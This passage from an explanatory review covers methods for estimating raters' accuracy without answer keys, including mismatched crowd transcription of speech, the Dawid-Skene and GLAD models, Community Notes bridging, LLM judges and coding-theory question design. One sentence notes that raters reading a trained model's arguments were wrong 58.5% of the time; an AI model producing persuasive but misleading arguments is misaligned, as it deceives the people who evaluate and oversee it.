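| Cantonese | 68.4% | 63.8% | 57.2% | 32.8% |
| Hungarian | 68.6% | 63.5% | 57.0% | 39.6% |
| Mandarin | 71.3% | 64.9% | 58.2% | 32.2% |
| Swahili | 63.0% | 58.8% | 44.3% | 35.3% |

Foreign listeners' transcripts improved the recognisers more than self-training did, even though self-training used several times as much audio. The improvement was largest for Swahili, perhaps because most of its consonants are pronounced almost as in English.

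Kong, Jyothi and Hasegawa-Johnson (2016), in *Performance Improvements of Probabilistic Transcript-Adapted ASR with Recurrent Neural Network*, later reduced the errors further by using knowledge of the target language. For Greek, mismatched transcripts alone had lowered the phone error rate from 69.7% to 63.7%. Adding information from Greek Wikipedia about which words exist and which tend to follow one another lowered it to 57.2%. Replacing the transducer with a neural network lowered the error in four other languages by 2 to 3 percentage points, although the network also learned from ten minutes of data in the target language.

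### Native transcripts and modern speech models

Recognisers still did much better when trained on native transcripts than on mismatched ones. In *Deep Auto-encoder Based Multi-task Learning Using Probabilistic Transcriptions*, Das, Hasegawa-Johnson and Veselý (2017) report what they believed were the best results up to then for recognisers with no native transcripts in the target language. The phone error rate for Swahili was 43.7%, compared with 34.3% for a recogniser trained on native transcripts of a similar amount of speech. The corresponding rates were 59.3% and 46.7% for Amharic, 57.7% and 48.4% for Dinka, and 52.0% and 28.3% for Mandarin.

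Mismatched transcripts from ten workers cost about $500 for each hour of audio, so an organiser who can find one native speaker able to write the language will often do better to hire her. An organiser can also combine the two kinds of transcript. Hasegawa-Johnson and colleagues report that adding 12 to 48 minutes of native transcripts to ten hours of mismatched ones lowers the phone error rate.

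All these experiments date from 2015 to 2017, and the recognisers they improved on were weak. Das and colleagues trained theirs on about four hours of transcribed speech in six languages. Multilingual speech models are now trained on far more audio and can transcribe Hindi, Russian or Mandarin directly, so the method now has little practical use for languages like these. It might still help with a language that has no good recogniser and few people who can write it, but a fair test would have to start from a modern model.

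People who do not know a language might still add something to a machine's transcription of it. *Analysis of Mismatched Transcriptions Generated by Humans and Machines for Under-Resourced Languages* (Do, Chen and colleagues, 2016) compared foreign listeners with speech recognisers trained on other languages. The two had similar patterns of error but made different specific mistakes, so each might be able to correct the other.

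### Choosing listeners by their native language

Transcribers' native language can matter more than their number. In *Clustering-based Phonetic Projection in Mismatched Crowdsourcing Channels for Low-resourced ASR*, Chen, Hasegawa-Johnson and colleagues (2016) had English and Mandarin speakers transcribe Cantonese. With three transcripts of each clip, the phone error rate was 63.2% for the English speakers and 35.5% for the Mandarin speakers. Doubling the number of English speakers lowered their rate only to 62.7%. Mandarin, like Cantonese, uses pitch to distinguish words, and the Mandarin speakers typed in a spelling system that marks pitch.

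The English speakers' transcripts were still useful as a supplement. The error rate fell to 30.6% when Chen and colleagues combined three transcripts from each group, and to 25.5% when they used a method that first grouped matching English and Mandarin spellings. A simple vote that accepted a sound only where both groups agreed had an error rate of 64.5%.

Their tone data also show that the condition for recovery can hold in theory but be of little practical use. Mandarin speakers marked the Cantonese high level tone as Mandarin's high level tone 56.8% of the time, and marked the Cantonese mid level tone that way 56.2% of the time. The probabilities for the other three Mandarin tones were also close. The two distributions differ, so combining marks from enough listeners could distinguish the tones. But if each listener's mark is independent, it would take about 300 marks on average to reach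 odds of 20 to 1 that a high level tone was not a mid level one, compared with about 40 to distinguish it from the low falling tone.

An organiser could instead look for listeners whose own language makes the missing distinction. *Language coverage for mismatched crowdsourcing* (Varshney, Jyothi and Hasegawa-Johnson, 2017) treats this as an optimisation problem, in which the organiser picks the combination of native languages most likely to produce a faithful transcript. The organiser can also split each sound into simple features and assign each feature to the people who hear it best.

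English-speaking crowds are also small compared with the number of people who could listen. In *On Employing a Highly Mismatched Crowd for Speech Transcription*, Radadia, Kumar and colleagues recruited pupils at Gujarati- and Marathi-language schools and villagers who spoke Telugu. They knew little English and no Russian, and transcribed 500 spoken Russian words in their own scripts. Volunteers at an Indian technology company transcribed the same words in English letters. A program converted all the transcriptions into Russian sounds and compared them with a vocabulary of 5,000 words.

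Radadia and colleagues' channel allowed for sounds that listeners add as well as those they drop or replace. It recovered 73.8% of the words from four transcripts in Indian scripts, while a sound-by-sound vote recovered 47%. Adding the two English transcripts raised these figures to 79.1% and 55%. But more raters can make the answer worse if the model of their errors is poor enough. When Radadia and colleagues ran the Hindi experiment's channel on the same data, it recovered 46% of the words from a single English transcript but only 40% from all six, because it could not represent a run of added sounds and gave very low scores to correct words.

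### What made it work

The decoder chose each answer from a closed vocabulary of 2,444 or 5,000 words. Most of these sounded nothing like what the workers had typed, so the decoder could rule out nearly all of them even from a very distorted transcript. The vocabulary has to contain the right answer, because otherwise this kind of decoder returns the nearest wrong word without flagging an error.

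*Feasibility of Post-Editing Speech Transcriptions with a Mismatched Crowd* (Radadia and Karande, 2016) tested whether people could correct a speech recogniser's output in a language they did not know. Listeners heard words in five languages and chose from four similar spellings and "none of the above". When the right spelling was included, they chose it between 45% of the time (Arabic, where the options were most similar) and 71% of the time (Spanish, where they were least similar), compared with 20% to 25% for guessing. When it was missing, most listeners picked a wrong spelling instead of "none of the above".

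The Hindi experiment needed a Hindi speaker to write out an hour of speech for calibration. Liu, Jyothi and colleagues avoided this step for each new language, but only because native speakers had already transcribed six other languages.

Radadia and colleagues came closest to estimating the channel without true labels. They matched each Russian word's transcripts to the most similar word in the vocabulary and estimated the channel as if these guesses were correct. They then used the channel to improve the guesses and repeated the process. After five rounds, accuracy was 78.95%, almost the same as with true labels. But the method still relied on a lot of outside knowledge. The vocabulary listed the pronunciation of every possible answer, and the step that turned letters into Russian sounds had been trained on spellings paired with known pronunciations.

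**Stable errors rooted in the listener's native language.** People learn early which sound differences matter in their own language, and they apply the same distinctions to every language they hear. This leads them to mishear some sounds, and *A case study on using speech-to-translation alignments for language documentation* (2017) cites research showing that these illusions can be quite difficult to overcome. In the paper's experiment, the participants whose language was closest to the recorded one produced the best transcripts.

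Because the errors come from the listener's language, an organiser can measure them on one group of English speakers and use the results for another. Liu, Jyothi and colleagues did not have to model each of their more than 2,500 transcribers separately. Radadia and colleagues found that the errors were highly correlated across the four scripts, and used a single error model for pupils, villagers and office workers.

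## How can raters' errors be estimated without an answer key?

The Hindi decoder relied on a Hindi speaker's transcript of an hour of speech, which showed how English speakers mishear Hindi. Organisers often have no such expert, but they can still see how often raters agree with one another. Under certain assumptions, this is enough to work out how often each rater is right.

Dawid and Skene (1979) introduced the standard method in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error-Rates Using the EM Algorithm*. They worked with patient records that contained observers' mistakes, without access to the patients' true answers.

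### The model

Each item has a true label that nobody sees. A share π_k of the items has the true label k. Each rater m has her own confusion matrix, in which θ_m(k, j) is the probability that she reports j when the truth is k. The raters err independently given the truth, so the probability that M raters report the labels z₁ to z_M for an item is

Σ π_k × θ₁(k, z₁) × … × θ_M(k, z_M), summed over the possible true labels k.

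Each term in this sum has the same form as the Hindi decoder's formula, with a label in place of a word. But the organiser now knows neither the truth nor the channel. They look for the shares and matrices that make all the collected reports as probable as possible.

With five raters and four labels, the organiser must estimate 60 unknown probabilities in the matrices and three more for the shares. Ibrahim, Traganitis and colleagues (2024), in *Learning From Crowdsourced Noisy Labels*, point out that the number of reports needed grows at least in proportion to the number of raters times the square of the number of labels. The organiser can therefore learn little about a rater's matrix if she has labelled only a few items.

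### Two alternating steps

Dawid and Skene used expectation-maximisation, the procedure that lined up Hindi sounds with English letters. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026), a protocol for labelling data with language models, gives the two steps, which amount to this:

1. Using the current shares and matrices, work out how probable each true label is for each item. The probability of label k is proportional to π_k times the product of θ_m(k, z_m) over the item's raters.
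2. Treat these probabilities as fractional labels and use them to re-estimate the shares and matrices. The new π_k is the average probability of label k over all items. The new θ_m(k, j) is the total probability of label k on the items that rater m called j, divided by its total on all the items she labelled.

In this invented example, three raters mark the same 1,000 legal citations as real or fake. Half the citations are fake, and each rater is as likely to mislabel a real citation as a fake one. All three agree on 510 citations. Rater 3 disagrees with the other two on 230, rater 2 on 150, and rater 1 on 110. The organiser can start by treating the majority verdict as the truth, which makes rater 1 wrong on 110 citations and so 89% accurate. The table shows the results when the organiser repeats the steps and estimates a single accuracy for each rater.

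| Estimate | Rater 1 | Rater 2 | Rater 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First (majority verdict as truth) | 89.0% | 85.0% | 77.0% |
| Second | 87.8% | 82.4% | 72.4% |
| Fourth | 88.1% | 81.4% | 70.6% |
| Limit | 90% | 80% | 70% |

Judging raters against the majority vote makes raters 2 and 3 look more accurate than they are, because each rater's own vote counts toward it. Later rounds of the algorithm, which Dawid and Skene called "slow but sure", correct this.

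With the better estimates, the organiser knows which verdicts to trust. The majority is right about 99% of the time when all three raters agree, 94% when rater 3 disagrees, 84% when rater 2 does, and 51% when rater 1 does. No verdict changes here, because the majority is more likely to be right than wrong in every case. An extra rater would be most useful on the 110 citations where rater 1 disagrees with the other two, since the majority is barely more likely to be right than wrong on those.

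### Accuracy from agreement alone

In this simple case, the organiser can find the answer without the algorithm. Two raters agree when both are right or both are wrong. If their accuracies are p_i and p_j and their errors are independent, the probability that they agree is

a = p_i p_j + (1 − p_i)(1 − p_j),

which rearranges to

2a − 1 = (2p_i − 1)(2p_j − 1).

The quantity 2p − 1 is 0 for a rater who tosses a coin and 1 for one who is always right. Raters 1 and 2 agree on 74% of the citations, raters 1 and 3 on 66%, and raters 2 and 3 on 62%, so the three values of 2a − 1 are 0.48, 0.32 and 0.24. Multiplying the first two and dividing by the third leaves only rater 1:

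(2p₁ − 1)² = 0.48 × 0.32 / 0.24 = 0.64.

So 2p₁ − 1 is 0.8, and the first rater's accuracy, p₁, is 0.9. Dividing 0.48 and 0.32 by 0.8 gives 2p − 1 values of 0.6 and 0.4 for the other two raters, so their accuracies are 0.8 and 0.7.

However, 0.64 has a second square root, −0.8, which leads to accuracies of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3. Three raters with these accuracies would agree with one another exactly as often as the good ones, so collecting ratings on more citations would not tell the two groups apart. We can only choose between them by assuming that the raters beat chance. Knowing this about one rater is enough, because the equations then determine the accuracies of the other two.

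Two raters are too few for the calculation. An agreement rate of 74% could come from one perfect rater and one who is right 74% of the time, or from two who are each right about 85% of the time. Three raters are just enough, but they leave no spare equation for checking that their errors are independent.

### Which answers the data can single out

*Crowdsourcing via Annotator Co-occurrence Imputation and Provable Symmetric Nonnegative Matrix Factorization* (2021) says that when the 1979 algorithm appeared, nobody understood its identifiability, meaning whether unlimited data would determine a unique answer. Researchers later proved that the answer is unique for yes-or-no questions with one accuracy per rater, if every rater labels every item. Others extended the result to full confusion matrices by counting how often each combination of labels occurs among three raters.

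Three raters can be enough because their reports supply as many independent numbers as there are unknowns. With two labels, each rater has two unknown error rates, and the share of items with the first label is also unknown, so three raters give seven unknowns. Their reports can combine in eight ways, and the frequencies of these combinations must sum to one, which leaves seven independent numbers. Frequencies for triples of raters are hard to estimate when each person labels few items, which is one reason some methods, such as the one in *Crowdsourcing via Pairwise Co-occurrences* (2019), use pairs.

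These proofs identify an answer only up to a renaming of the labels. Three labels can be named in six ways, all of which fit the data equally well. *The Extended Dawid-Skene Model* (2019) handles this by starting the algorithm from matrices in which raters are almost always right, so that it settles on a nearby solution. This starting point also fitted new data better than the best of 30 random starting points.

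The assumption that raters beat chance is reasonable for most labelling, but less so when raters cannot check what they judge. The Upwork raters who read the trained model's arguments were wrong 58.5% of the time. If each had erred independently at that rate, this method would have estimated their accuracy at 58.5% and returned mostly wrong answers.

### Items that differ in difficulty

A confusion matrix gives a rater the same chance of error on every item that has the same true label. In 2009, Whitehill, Ruvolo and colleagues, in *Whose Vote Should Count More*, let items differ in difficulty as well. In their model, GLAD, the probability that rater i labels item j correctly is

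1 / (1 + e^(−α_i β_j)).

The rater's ability, α_i, is zero for someone who guesses and negative for someone who tends to give the opposite of the right answer. The item's easiness, β_j, is always positive, and when it is close to zero, everyone can only guess. The algorithm alternates as before, but its second step has no simple formula, so a program improves the ability and easiness values in small steps.

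Whitehill and colleagues tested this by simulating 50 raters labelling 1,000 images, half of them easy. Everyone was right about the easy images. On the hard ones, good raters were right 95% of the time and bad raters 54%. GLAD mislabelled 4.5% of the images, Dawid and Skene's method 8.4%, and a majority vote 11.2%. The paper says there were 25 good raters for every bad one, but with 48 good raters a majority vote would almost never fail. The results make sense if the ratio was reversed, with about two good raters and 48 bad ones.

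The older method does worse because it averages each rater's accuracy over easy and hard images. It would estimate that good raters are right 97.5% of the time and bad ones 77%. The best weight for a vote is the logarithm of the odds that the rater is right, so the method would give a good rater's vote about three times the weight of a bad one's. On the hard images, a good rater's vote should have about 18 times the weight.

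The gain was smaller with real people. Twenty Mechanical Turk workers labelled 160 photographs of smiles as Duchenne (involving the muscle around the eyes) or not, a distinction that even certified experts find difficult. GLAD's labels matched those of two such experts on 125 photographs, compared with 115 for a majority vote and 102 for labelling every smile non-Duchenne.

GLAD can represent hard items but not misleading ones. Since β_j is positive, a rater with positive ability is right at least half the time on every item, so the model cannot describe the items on which four raters in five choose the wrong answer. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* gives a version in which β_j can be negative, which would allow for misleading items. But reversing both the sign of β_j and the item's true label leaves the probability of every report unchanged, so we cannot tell from the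 reports whether an item is easy or misleading.

### When raters share a misconception

Suppose that raters 1 and 2 learned about citations from the same faulty guide. They are still right 90% and 80% of the time, but they are now both wrong on 8% of the citations instead of 2%. This raises their agreement from 74% to 86%. Rater 3 has not read the guide, and agrees with each of them as often as before. The first equation now gives

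(2p₁ − 1)² = 0.72 × 0.32 / 0.24 = 0.96.

The method therefore estimates rater 1's accuracy at about 0.99 and rater 2's at about 0.87, although neither has improved. Its estimate of rater 3's accuracy falls from 0.70 to 0.66, even though her disagreement is the only sign that the other two are wrong.

The effect on confidence is worse. When raters 1 and 2 outvote rater 3, the model gives their answer a 99.7% chance of being right, but the true figure is 81%. The model still reproduces the frequency of every combination of reports exactly, so the organiser couldn't detect the error from the data. A slightly stronger shared misconception would be detectable, because at 88% agreement the equations give rater 1 an accuracy above 100%.

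A misconception that all the raters share may not change how often they agree. In the first section's example, raters who were misled on three items in ten agreed exactly as often as raters who are right 80% of the time on every item. This method would therefore estimate each rater's accuracy at 80%, when it is actually 62%.

The method finds the labels that best explain why the raters agree. These labels are the true ones if the raters agree only because of the truth, but a common false belief can explain their agreement just as well. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* accordingly recommends the method when an organiser suspects biases specific to individual raters. This recommendation doesn't cover biases that all the raters share.

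### A test with lay judgments of fact

In *Collective inference of the truth of propositions from crowd probability judgments*, Stinson, van den Bosch and colleagues (2025) tested how well this works with real non-experts. They asked 376 US citizens to judge the same 1,200 general-knowledge claims, such as that the first handheld digital calculator dates from the 1960s. Half of the claims were true, and participants had 20 seconds to mark each one's probability from 0 to 100%.

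Stinson and colleagues estimated how each rater spreads her ratings over five ranges when a claim is true and when it is false. They fitted these patterns with expectation-maximisation, using no true labels. The table compares the result with simpler methods. The odds in the table are the probability that a claim is true divided by the probability that it is false.

| Method | Ratings per claim | True labels used | Accuracy |
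|---|---|---|---|
| One person chosen at random | 1 | None | About 62% |
| Majority vote | 10 or more | None | About 70% |
| Average probability | 100 | None | About 75% |
| Average of the logarithm of the odds | 50 or more | None | About 77% |
| The same, corrected for each person's bias and confidence | 50 or more | 600 | About 82% |
| Expectation-maximisation | 50 or more | None | About 83% |

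If these people had erred independently, the majority vote would have kept improving as more of them were added. It levelled off at around 70%, so they must have shared many errors.

Expectation-maximisation did better because raters differed. When Stinson and colleagues corrected everyone's ratings by the same formula, accuracy did not improve, but correcting each person's ratings individually raised it by about five percentage points. General-knowledge questions suit a method that uses such differences, because some people know the answer, and those who do agree with one another. If none of the raters could answer a question, there would be no such people for the method to identify.

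Most participants also had more help than raters usually get. Six of the seven groups saw the correct answers, either after each claim or after each block of 50. The groups did not differ significantly, so this feedback may not have mattered much.

The method's probabilities were too extreme, as in the example of the faulty guide. Stinson and colleagues attribute this to the assumption of independence, which fails because people draw on overlapping evidence.

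### A few trusted labels

One remedy is to have an expert label a small number of items. Stinson and colleagues used 100 claims with known answers to correct the overconfidence. They divided the log odds by one constant and added another, choosing both to fit the known answers. The corrected probabilities were accurate on 950 other claims. In the example of the faulty guide, dividing by about 4 would bring the 99.7% down to the correct 81%. This method mostly corrects the confidence without changing the verdicts.

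True labels also help when each person has rated only one claim, which is too few ratings to estimate that person's habits. Stinson and colleagues trained a formula that uses the average and spread of a claim's ratings, along with three other measures of their distribution, to predict whether the claim is true. Trained on at least 100 labelled claims and given 188 ratings of each new claim, the formula performed about as well as expectation-maximisation.

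A few checked labels are more informative if the organiser chooses the items well. Checking one citation on which all three raters agree is almost enough to rule out the mirror-image solution, because their shared answer is correct for about 99% of such citations under one solution and about 1% under the other. To test whether raters 1 and 2 share a misconception, the organiser should check citations on which they outvote rater 3. If both have read the faulty guide, there is about a 99% chance that they are wrong on at least one of 20 such citations. Under the model that assumes independence, the chance is only 6%.

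Steinhardt, Valiant and Charikar (2016), in *Avoiding Imposters and Delinquents*, proved that an organiser can use trusted ratings to find good items even when most raters are useless or hostile. They assume that a fraction α of the raters is reliable and that the organiser wants to select the best fraction β of the items while losing at most ε in average quality. With equal numbers of raters and items, it is enough for each rater to rate on the order of 1/(βα³ε⁴) items and for the organiser to rate on the order of log(1/(αβε))/(βε²). Neither number grows with the number of raters.

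The proof relies on reliable raters roughly agreeing about which items are best, so that they form a large group with similar ratings. If a fifth of the raters are reliable, there can be at most five separate groups of that size. A program finds the groups by filling in the ratings that people did not give. The organiser then rates a few random items and keeps the group whose ratings match.

The organiser's own ratings are essential when fewer than half of the raters are reliable, because hostile raters could behave exactly like reliable ones except that they all shuffle, in the same way, which items get which ratings. As a group, they would look just as consistent as the honest raters.

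This guarantee can require a lot of work from each rater. If the reliable fraction falls from a half to a quarter, the bound on each rater's work rises eightfold, and halving ε raises it sixteenfold. The reliable raters also have to err independently and, on average, rank the items much as the organiser does. If every lay rater shares a misconception, no reliable group exists, and a non-expert organiser may share it too and choose the wrong group.

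### Modelling the correlation

Another remedy is to drop the assumption of independence and estimate the correlation too. With three raters there are not enough equations for this. Suppose that the organiser hires rater 4, who is right 75% of the time, errs independently, and agrees with raters 1, 2 and 3 on 70%, 65% and 60% of the citations. Using only raters 1, 3 and 4, the organiser gets

(2p₁ − 1)² = 0.32 × 0.40 / 0.20 = 0.64,

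which puts rater 1's accuracy at the correct 0.9. Raters 1, 2 and 3 had given 0.99. The contradiction shows that some of the errors are correlated.

The data do not show which raters share a misconception. If raters 1 and 2 share one, the four accuracies are 0.90, 0.80, 0.70 and 0.75. The data fit equally well if raters 3 and 4 share one, with accuracies of 0.99, 0.87, 0.66 and 0.70. A fifth independent rater would make it possible to identify the pair, but only if the organiser could assume that at most one pair shares a misconception. With 20 raters, there are 190 possible pairs.

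In large crowds, two people may have rated few or none of the same items. Stinson and colleagues therefore think such models need more data than many applications will have. Outside knowledge can reduce the number of possibilities. For example, an organiser who knows that raters 1 and 2 used the same guide, or are versions of the same language model, can include only that pair's correlation.

### Community Notes

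Community Notes is a system on the social network X in which users write notes that correct or add context to posts, and other users rate how helpful the notes are. Raters who share a political outlook tend to make correlated judgments, so a simple majority would favour the larger camp. The core of the system's bridging method estimates each rater's outlook from her ratings and separates it from the note's general appeal. It predicts the rating that user u gives to note n as

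μ + b_u + h_n + v_u × w_n.

Here μ is the overall average, b_u is how generous the user is, and h_n is the note's helpfulness across viewpoints. The last term is the product of the user's viewpoint v_u and the note's slant w_n, and it is positive when the two match. A program fits all these numbers to the ratings, with a penalty for large values. The penalty is heavier on h_n than on the viewpoint terms, so the program attributes approval to a shared viewpoint where it can. The system shows a note to everyone only if h_n is high enough.

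Suppose that 80% of raters have a viewpoint of −1 and 20% have +1, that μ is 0.5, and that all raters are equally generous. Everyone in the larger camp rates one note 1, and everyone in the smaller camp rates it 0. The note's average rating is 0.8, but a slant of −0.5 explains all of the ratings, so its helpfulness is 0. Both camps rate a second note 0.7. Its average is lower, but its helpfulness is 0.2, so the bridging method ranks it higher.

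The method requires no expert labels or advance information about the raters' politics. But it does require ratings from people who disagree on other notes, and it holds back accurate notes that only one side accepts. It can remove only errors that follow the division it has found, so a mistake that both sides make raises h_n just as an accurate correction would.

### Experts and crowd workers together

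Zhang, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *BayesJudge*, used a related model to combine verdicts from judges who compare two summaries of the same text and choose the first, the second or a tie. The model gives each person a confusion matrix and starts by assuming that their verdicts are usually right. One of the datasets has judgments from three experts and five crowd workers, and the researchers added judgments from GPT-4o-mini, a small language model. Because this dataset has no answer key, they hid one person's verdicts at a time and tried to predict them from everyone else's.

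| Method | Accuracy in predicting an expert | Accuracy in predicting a crowd worker |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 44.8% | 64.7% |
| GLAD | 44.3% | 63.6% |
| BayesJudge, people only | 43.7% | 68.9% |
| BayesJudge, people and GPT-4o-mini | 65.3% | 42.3% |

When only people gave verdicts, the five crowd workers outnumbered the experts, and the model's consensus followed the crowd. Adding GPT-4o-mini moved the consensus towards the experts. Zhang and colleagues checked this by keeping the confusion matrices from the combined model but predicting from the people's verdicts alone. The accuracies were 67.0% for experts and 43.3% for crowd workers, so the language model's main effect was to change the estimates of how each person errs.

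Neither result shows which summaries were better. The algorithm estimates people's reliability relative to a consensus, and adding a few votes changed whose consensus it used. The organiser needs an independent reason to trust the experts before preferring the second version.

Zhang and colleagues also tried smaller panels, always with GPT-4o-mini. With one expert and one crowd worker, the two estimated confusion matrices were barely distinguishable. With one expert and three crowd workers, the crowd workers' tendency to choose ties began to show, but the expert's pattern remained unclear. The difference became clear with two experts and four crowd workers. These comparisons rely on how the matrices look, because the true ones are unknown. In a simulation with known matrices, the method closely recovered those of an expert and a novice from 1,000 comparisons, but it also used labels from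 two simulated language models whose only bias was position bias.

Language models often favour a summary because of its position, and Zhang and colleagues could estimate this bias without an expert by showing each pair in both orders. If θ measures how much a model prefers summary A and β how much it favours the first position, the log-odds of it choosing A over B are 2θ + 2β when A comes first and 2θ − 2β when A comes second. A quarter of their sum is θ, and a quarter of the first minus the second is β. Claude Haiku 4.5's choice depended on the order for 908 pairs, and it chose whichever summary came second in 794 of them. Swapping the order would not expose a preference for longer summaries, because the same summary is longer in both orders.

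## Can a question be redesigned so that non-experts can answer it?

Estimating raters' error rates doesn't help if their answers are unrelated to the truth. People who know nothing about dogs can only guess at the breed in a photograph, and no calculation will recover the breed from a thousand such guesses. But they can see whether the dog has a short nose. Asking them about noses instead of breeds produces useful answers, provided the organiser can infer the breed from those answers.

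### Splitting a hard label into easy ones

*Reliable Crowdsourcing for Multi-Class Labeling using Coding Theory* (Vempaty, Varshney and Varshney, 2013) uses four dog breeds as an example. Pekingese are small with snub noses, mastiffs are large with snub noses, Maltese are small with long noses, and Salukis are large with long noses. Among these four, a worker who reports a small dog with a snub nose has identified a Pekingese, even if she has never heard of the breed.

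With only these two answers, a single mistake gives the wrong breed. Engineers who send data over an unreliable line solve the same problem with an error-correcting code. They send more digits than the message needs, chosen so that any two messages differ in several places. The receiver then picks the message that differs least from what arrived. Vempaty and colleagues treat each worker's yes or no as one digit.

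Suppose an organiser wants to tell apart four invented species of beetle and asks five raters one question each. The table gives the right answers for each species.

| Species | Rater 1: red? | Rater 2: red? | Rater 3: spotted? | Rater 4: spotted? | Rater 5: long feelers? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| B | Yes | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| C | No | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
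| D | No | No | No | No | No |

The beetle is species A, but rater 2 wrongly says it is not red. The answers are then yes, no, yes, yes, no. They differ from row A in one place, from C in two, from D in three and from B in four, so the organiser correctly picks A. The two colour raters disagree, but the other answers describe a spotted beetle with short feelers, which can only be A.

Any two rows differ in at least three places, so one wrong answer never makes another species the best match. If each answer is right 80% of the time, the errors are independent, and the organiser breaks ties by guessing, the five answers identify the species about 78% of the time. If three of the raters had judged colour and two had judged spots, they would have identified it 72% of the time.

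If both colour raters are wrong, perhaps because poor light darkened the photograph, the answers match row C in all but one place, so the organiser picks the wrong species. The code corrects scattered errors better than shared ones. In Vempaty and colleagues' simulations, the code's advantage over majority voting was larger when workers judged independently than when they relied on a common source of information.

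### Are the easy questions really easier?

A rater who gets the whole label wrong is often right about part of it. A label made up of three yes-or-no features has eight possible values. If a rater picks the right value 30% of the time, and her mistakes are spread evenly over the seven wrong values, three of those seven still have the right answer for any given feature. She is therefore right about that feature 30% + 70% × 3/7, or 60%, of the time.

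Vempaty and colleagues' simulations rely on this effect. In their model, a worker first decides on a breed and then answers the question about size accordingly, so the organiser could ask for the breed instead. If all workers are equally reliable and their mistakes are spread evenly, choosing the breed named most often is the best possible rule, and a code that keeps only a yes or no from each worker cannot beat it. The majority vote in their comparison also kept only a yes or no. Any further advantage has to come from workers who can judge a dog's size without knowing its breed, which the model leaves out.

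Vempaty and colleagues' test with real people doesn't measure this either, because nobody had asked the workers yes-or-no questions. The test used existing data in which ten Mechanical Turk workers had scored each of 100 texts from 0 to 100 for an emotion. Vempaty and colleagues divided the scale into eight ranges and converted the scores into yes-or-no answers. The code made fewer errors than majority voting for joy, sadness and surprise, more for disgust and fear, and the same number for anger. Both methods were wrong 38.3% of the time on average across the six emotions. Vempaty and colleagues left a test that asks workers yes-or-no questions for later work. *Sequential Multi-Class Labeling in Crowdsourcing* (2017), which builds on the same kind of code, cites earlier observations that crowd workers usually lack the expertise to answer non-binary questions reliably.

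A mathematically good code can also require hard questions. One question in the code for the emotion data would ask whether the anger in a text falls in the first, fifth, sixth or seventh of the eight ranges, so a rater would have to score the anger before answering. The code for four classes and ten workers has three workers separate the first and fourth classes from the second and third. With the dogs, this would mean separating Pekingese and Salukis from mastiffs and Maltese, and no obvious visible feature does that.

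Studies of speech provide better evidence about easy questions. Linguists mark which words a speaker stresses and where phrases end, which takes training and 10 to 100 times the length of the recording. *Models of dataset size, question design, and cross-language speech perception* (Hasegawa-Johnson, Cole and colleagues, 2015) describes a simpler method. Untrained listeners hear a recording twice and mark the words that stand out and the places where the speaker breaks up the text. Each word's score is the share of listeners who marked it.

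In one test, ten Hindi speakers listened to ten Hindi recordings of about 25 seconds each and marked the breaks and the words that seemed to stand out. On a scale from 0 (chance) to 1, they agreed with one another at 0.52 about the breaks but only 0.25 about the emphasis. They also agreed moderately with a trained linguist about the breaks but only slightly about the emphasis. For emphasis, the linguist had marked every clear rise in pitch, which in Hindi occurs on nearly every content word. The linguist and the listeners were therefore marking different things, so their disagreement does not show that the listeners were wrong. Simplifying a question for non-experts may change what it measures, even if their answers are reliable.

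### Matching questions to raters

A crowd can sometimes answer a set of questions that none of its members could answer alone. Hasegawa-Johnson and colleagues illustrate this with an invented language that has eight versions of a consonant such as "k", which differ in whether the vocal cords vibrate (voicing), whether a puff of breath follows (aspiration), and whether the throat tightens (pharyngealisation). Hindi speakers learn letters for voicing and aspiration in kindergarten, and Arabic speakers learn letters for voicing and pharyngealisation. Speakers write down the nearest letter in their own alphabet, and the organiser works out two features from each letter. The letters count as votes on voicing from both groups, on aspiration from Hindi speakers only, and on pharyngealisation from Arabic speakers only.

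Hiring raters whose own language separates "p" from "b" at the same point as Hindi could reduce systematic error as well as random error. If most English speakers hear a Hindi "p" as a "b", their vote on voicing will be wrong however many of them take part. Raters with a better-matched language could avoid most of this mishearing and make a calibration set less necessary.

The match is never perfect, because no two languages pronounce a feature in exactly the same way. Some combinations of features also exist in neither group's language, and Hasegawa-Johnson and colleagues expect more variable answers for these. They described an imaginary language and interface, so they had no results to report. A University of Illinois project later set out to send each feature to people whose native language contains it. The nearest evidence is the Cantonese experiment, in which Mandarin speakers, who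 are used to listening for pitch, did far better than English speakers. But those raters transcribed whole sounds, so the experiment did not test splitting the task by feature.

Varshney and colleagues treat the choice of languages as a weighted set cover problem. In its general form, each language covers certain features and has a weight, which can reflect unreliability as well as wages. The organiser looks for the collection of languages with the lowest total weight that covers every feature.

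### Letting raters skip

An organiser who does not know what each rater can judge could let raters decide which questions to answer. *Multi-object Classification via Crowdsourcing with a Reject Option* (Li, Vempaty and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of an Italian listening to Hindi. Italian does not use aspiration to distinguish words, so he cannot tell an aspirated "k" from a plain one and could only guess.

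Guesses make an unweighted vote less accurate. If five raters are each right 80% of the time about aspiration, their majority is right 94% of the time. If ten people who answer by tossing a coin join the vote, the majority is right only 80% of the time. The Italian rater, who would be guessing about aspiration, should therefore skip that question and answer the one about voicing.

Li and colleagues give more weight to raters who skip less. Each rater's answers have the weight

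μ^(−n),

where μ is the average accuracy of the answers that people choose to give and n is the number of questions that this rater answered. If μ is 0.8, the answers of someone who answered all three questions count about 1.56 times as much as those of someone who answered one. The reasoning is that people who can answer more questions are probably more skilled. The organiser can estimate μ from test questions or by treating the majority's answers as correct.

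However, this rule gives the most weight to anyone who guesses at every question, and paying raters per answer encourages such guessing. When the estimated share of guessers is high enough, Li and colleagues discard everyone who answered every question, including the most capable honest raters. Their method beat majority voting in simulations, but they did not test it on people.

The simulations also assume that raters know when they cannot tell. This is plausible for the Italian, who may notice that the two sounds seem identical. But an English speaker who hears a Hindi "p" as a "b" may feel no doubt and so not skip the question.

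### Asking specialists what they can rule out

A rater gives a complementary label by ruling out one option without saying which is right, as when a cardiologist says that her patient's trouble is not heart disease. Yin and colleagues use such labels to estimate how often an AI system is right without an answer key.

One method needs a fixed list of K options and a specialist for each one. For every question, the organiser picks a specialist at random and asks only whether the answer is the option in her field. If she says yes, the organiser has an ordinary label, which gives the correct option, and if she says no, a complementary label, which rules one option out. Because the organiser picks at random, each wrong option is equally likely to be the one ruled out.

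The organiser then takes the questions on which the specialist said no, and counts how often the AI system's answer avoided the ruled-out option. Call this share q. A right answer always avoids it. A wrong answer coincides with it one time in K − 1. So if A is the system's accuracy,

1 − q = (1 − A) / (K − 1),

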